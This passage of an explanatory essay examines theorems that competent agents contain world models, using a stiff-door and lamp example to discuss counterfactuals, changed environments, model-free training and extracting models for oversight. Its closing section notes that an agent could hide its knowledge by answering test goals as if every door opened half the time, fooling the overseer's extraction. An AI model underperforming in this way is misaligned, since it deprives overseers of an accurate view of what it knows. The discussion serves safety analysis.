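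The table need not settle how two features of the same state affect each other. Suppose a lamp hangs above the stiff door and is lit whenever the door is open. A push leads to "open and lit" with probability 0.3 and to "shut and dark" with probability 0.7. Perhaps the opening door trips a switch that lights the lamp. Or perhaps a push sometimes lights the lamp, and a light sensor then releases the door. Both mechanisms produce the same table. The problem doesn't depend on the perfect match between door and lamp, because any joint probability can be split up in either direction:

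P(door) · P(lamp | door) = P(lamp) · P(door | lamp).

The missing fact makes no difference to a robot that only pursues new goals here. The table gives the consequences of every action it can take, so it can plan optimally for any goal about the door or the lamp. The table would show the direction only if the robot had an action that separates the door from the lamp, such as pushing with the bulb removed, since there would then be a row for that action.

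Counterfactual questions are harder still. Nayebi's Corollary 2 shows that even an exact table does not in general answer them, and his proof happens to fit the open door, which stays open with probability 0.5 whatever the robot does. Suppose a gust of wind comes from the left or the right with equal probability and decides what the door does. Here are two ways it might work:

| Gust | Robot waits | Robot pushes, mechanism 1 | Robot pushes, mechanism 2 |
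|---|---|---|---|
| from the left | stays open | stays open | swings shut |
| from the right | swings shut | swings shut | stays open |

Under either mechanism, both actions leave the door open half the time, so the transition table is the same. Suppose the robot waited and the door stayed open, which means the gust came from the left. If the robot had pushed instead, the door would have stayed open under mechanism 1 but not under mechanism 2.

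Some counterfactuals follow from the table. If the robot pushed the shut door and it opened, the door would have stayed shut had the robot waited, because waiting never opens it. In a deterministic environment, the table determines the answer to every such question about the next state.

### New goals and changed environments

Richens and Everitt ask what an agent must know if the environment changes while its task stays the same. The changes they consider are interventions on parts of the environment, such as fixing a variable at one value or adding noise to it. The agent is told what has changed but gets no chance to practise. One of their examples is a doctor who sorts patients by risk and moves to a ward where every patient has received a particular treatment. To keep sorting well, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

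They recover this knowledge by mixing interventions in different proportions until the agent's best decision changes. In the lamp example, suppose the robot must predict whether the door will be open after someone else's push. Normally it should predict "shut". Suppose that, with probability q, someone forces the lamp on. If the door controls the lamp, this does not affect the door, and the robot should predict "shut" for every q. If the lamp controls the door, the door is open with probability q + 0.3(1 − q), and the robot should change its prediction once q exceeds 2/7 (about 0.29). An observer can therefore infer the causal direction from whether the robot changes its prediction, and can calculate the 0.3 from the value of q at which it does.

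They prove that, for almost all environments of the kind they consider, an agent's optimal decisions under all such mixtures determine the full causal model of everything that affects its success. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the agent's regret, and the model may omit weak causal links.

The robot can keep using its old table when it gets a new goal, because every mechanism still works as before. When a change in the environment breaks one mechanism but not the others, the robot has to know which entries in the table depend on the broken one. For example, if the robot is told that the bulb is gone, it needs to know whether the lamp controls the door before it can decide whether to push or look for another way in. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than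 pursuing new goals.

The lamp example supports that conclusion, but the two theorems cover different situations. The 2024 proof assumes that the agent's decision does not influence the environment, as when a doctor classifies patients without treating them. In the 2025 setting, the agent's task is to influence the environment. Richens and Everitt expect the 2024 result to extend to such tasks but do not prove it.

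Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show what this gap means for predicting an agent. They imagine a medical AI that has learned the exact effects of two treatments on a group of patients. A doctor then wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two internal models fit everything the AI has done so far. Their chances of a good outcome can be worked out from the paper's equations:

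| Situation | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| original patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
| with the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| with the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The AI prefers treatment 1 for the original patients. With the second drug, it would keep that preference under the first model and reverse it under the second, and its past behaviour cannot show which model it has. Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out at least one decision in advance. Roughly, the condition is easier to meet if the new situation was common in training. In this example, 40% of the original patients had that blood pressure, which was too few to meet the condition.

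### Training without a model

Richens and colleagues claim that there is "no model-free path to general agents". Their theorem supports this claim if it is about what a competent agent's policy contains, but not if it is about how the agent must be trained. For instance, the Q-learning networks of Letcher and colleagues yielded accurate transition models without being trained to predict the next state.

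Richens and colleagues also argue that the result removes a key motivation for model-free training, because learning a model can't be avoided. This argument is weaker, because an engineer may choose model-free training for being easier to get working, and the theorem doesn't cover how much data or computation each method needs. Model-free training could be the most efficient way to get a good model without contradicting the theorem.

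They also point out that the theorem does not show that the agent uses its model for planning, or what it "knows" in any deeper sense. Suppose an engineer measures the door and stores in a robot the right first action for every either-or goal with ten trials. With four rows in the table and eleven thresholds for each, that makes 44 stored answers, plus a simple rule for carrying out the trials. Algorithm 1 recovers the door's probabilities from this robot to within 0.1, but the robot never predicts anything, and the engineer did all the learning. The robot would fail Thobani's test because it can't use the probabilities for anything else, and it might wait when given any other goal.

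In discussing emergent abilities, Richens and colleagues propose that training on a set of simple tasks could force an agent to learn enough about the world to generalise, in principle, to any task. The robot with 44 stored answers has this information but can't generalise. "In principle" therefore means that someone could extract the table and plan with it, though the agent itself may not be able to.

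The theorem assumes that the agent is competent at every goal up to some depth. There are too many such goals to store an answer for each, so a real agent that met this condition would almost certainly have to compute its answers from something more compact. This is a good reason to suspect that such an agent uses a model, but it depends on the agent being competent at all of these goals, and the proof uses only a few of them.

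Researchers can test whether a system uses a model by changing the model and observing how the system behaves. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When researchers edited the network's internal representation of the board, its predicted moves changed to match, even for positions that could not have appeared in training. Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of test risks circular reasoning, because consistent behaviour after an intervention already amounts to having a causal model. The warning seems fair if researchers assume the consistency, but in the Othello experiment they observed it.

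### Environments that are hard to model

If an agent's policy contains an accurate transition table, training the agent must be at least as hard as learning the table. Richens and colleagues infer that an agent cannot become generally competent in an environment where it cannot learn an accurate model. They mention openness, complexity, hidden common causes and limited data as obstacles to learning one in the real world.

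The inference is sound for data. Algorithm 1 collects no data from the environment, so anyone who could train a competent agent from a certain amount of experience could also get the table from the same experience. The inference is less certain for computation, because extracting a large table can itself take an enormous number of queries.

Unpredictability, which they also list among the obstacles, makes an environment hard to model only where the probabilities themselves are hard to learn, for instance because there are too many of them or because they keep changing. The stiff door is easy to model even though nobody can predict whether it will open on the next push, because a single probability describes its behavior completely.

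An agent that learns during its task can partly avoid this limit. An either-or goal requires the robot to commit itself with its first action, before it has touched the door, so a robot that knows nothing about the door will do badly. But if its task is to get a trolley through one of two doors, it can try each door twenty times and then use the better one. It needs no model at the start, only a good way of acquiring one. Richens and colleagues accept that some learning during the task will be necessary in environments like this, and note that the speed of interaction limits it. Their theorem therefore restricts agents that have to get things right without practice, and we can conclude much less from it about agents that can experiment first.

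### Checking capable agents

Several proposals for AI safety require an accurate model of the world, for example to check a plan before an agent carries it out. Richens and colleagues worry that capable agents will work in domains people can't model, and suggest extracting a model from the agent. Their error bound gets tighter as the agent gets better at long goals, and they expect the risks to grow with that ability too.

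An overseer needs to know how competent the agent is at the either-or goals, and can't infer this from its success at ordinary tasks. An agent that wanted to conceal what it knew could respond to these goals as if every door opened half the time. Algorithm 1 would then return 0.5 for each door, and the overseer would see no sign that anything was wrong.

The overseer also needs a list of states for phrasing the goals. In a domain that people don't understand, finding the right list may take most of the effort.

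Even a perfect table describes what the agent's actions would do, not what the agent wants. The questioner supplies the goals during extraction, so an overseer can't learn from the answers which goals the agent would pursue if left alone. The table could help an overseer infer those goals, since inverse reinforcement learning requires such a table, but that is a separate step with its own assumptions. Judging whether an action harmed someone usually requires knowing how that person would have fared otherwise, and Nayebi's Corollary 2 implies that an overseer can't answer that kind of question from the table.

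Checking an agent's plans against a model recovered from the same agent can also miss mistakes caused by the agent's false beliefs. The robot that believes each push opens the stiff door with probability 0.5 might plan to evacuate a room through it, expecting at least one of three pushes to work with probability 0.875. The true per-push probability is 0.3, which gives 0.657 for three pushes. An overseer who used the recovered 0.5 would also get 0.875 and approve the plan. To catch the mistake, the overseer needs an independent measurement of the door. The recovered table is then useful as a record of the robot's belief, which the overseer can compare with the measurement to find the error behind the plan.
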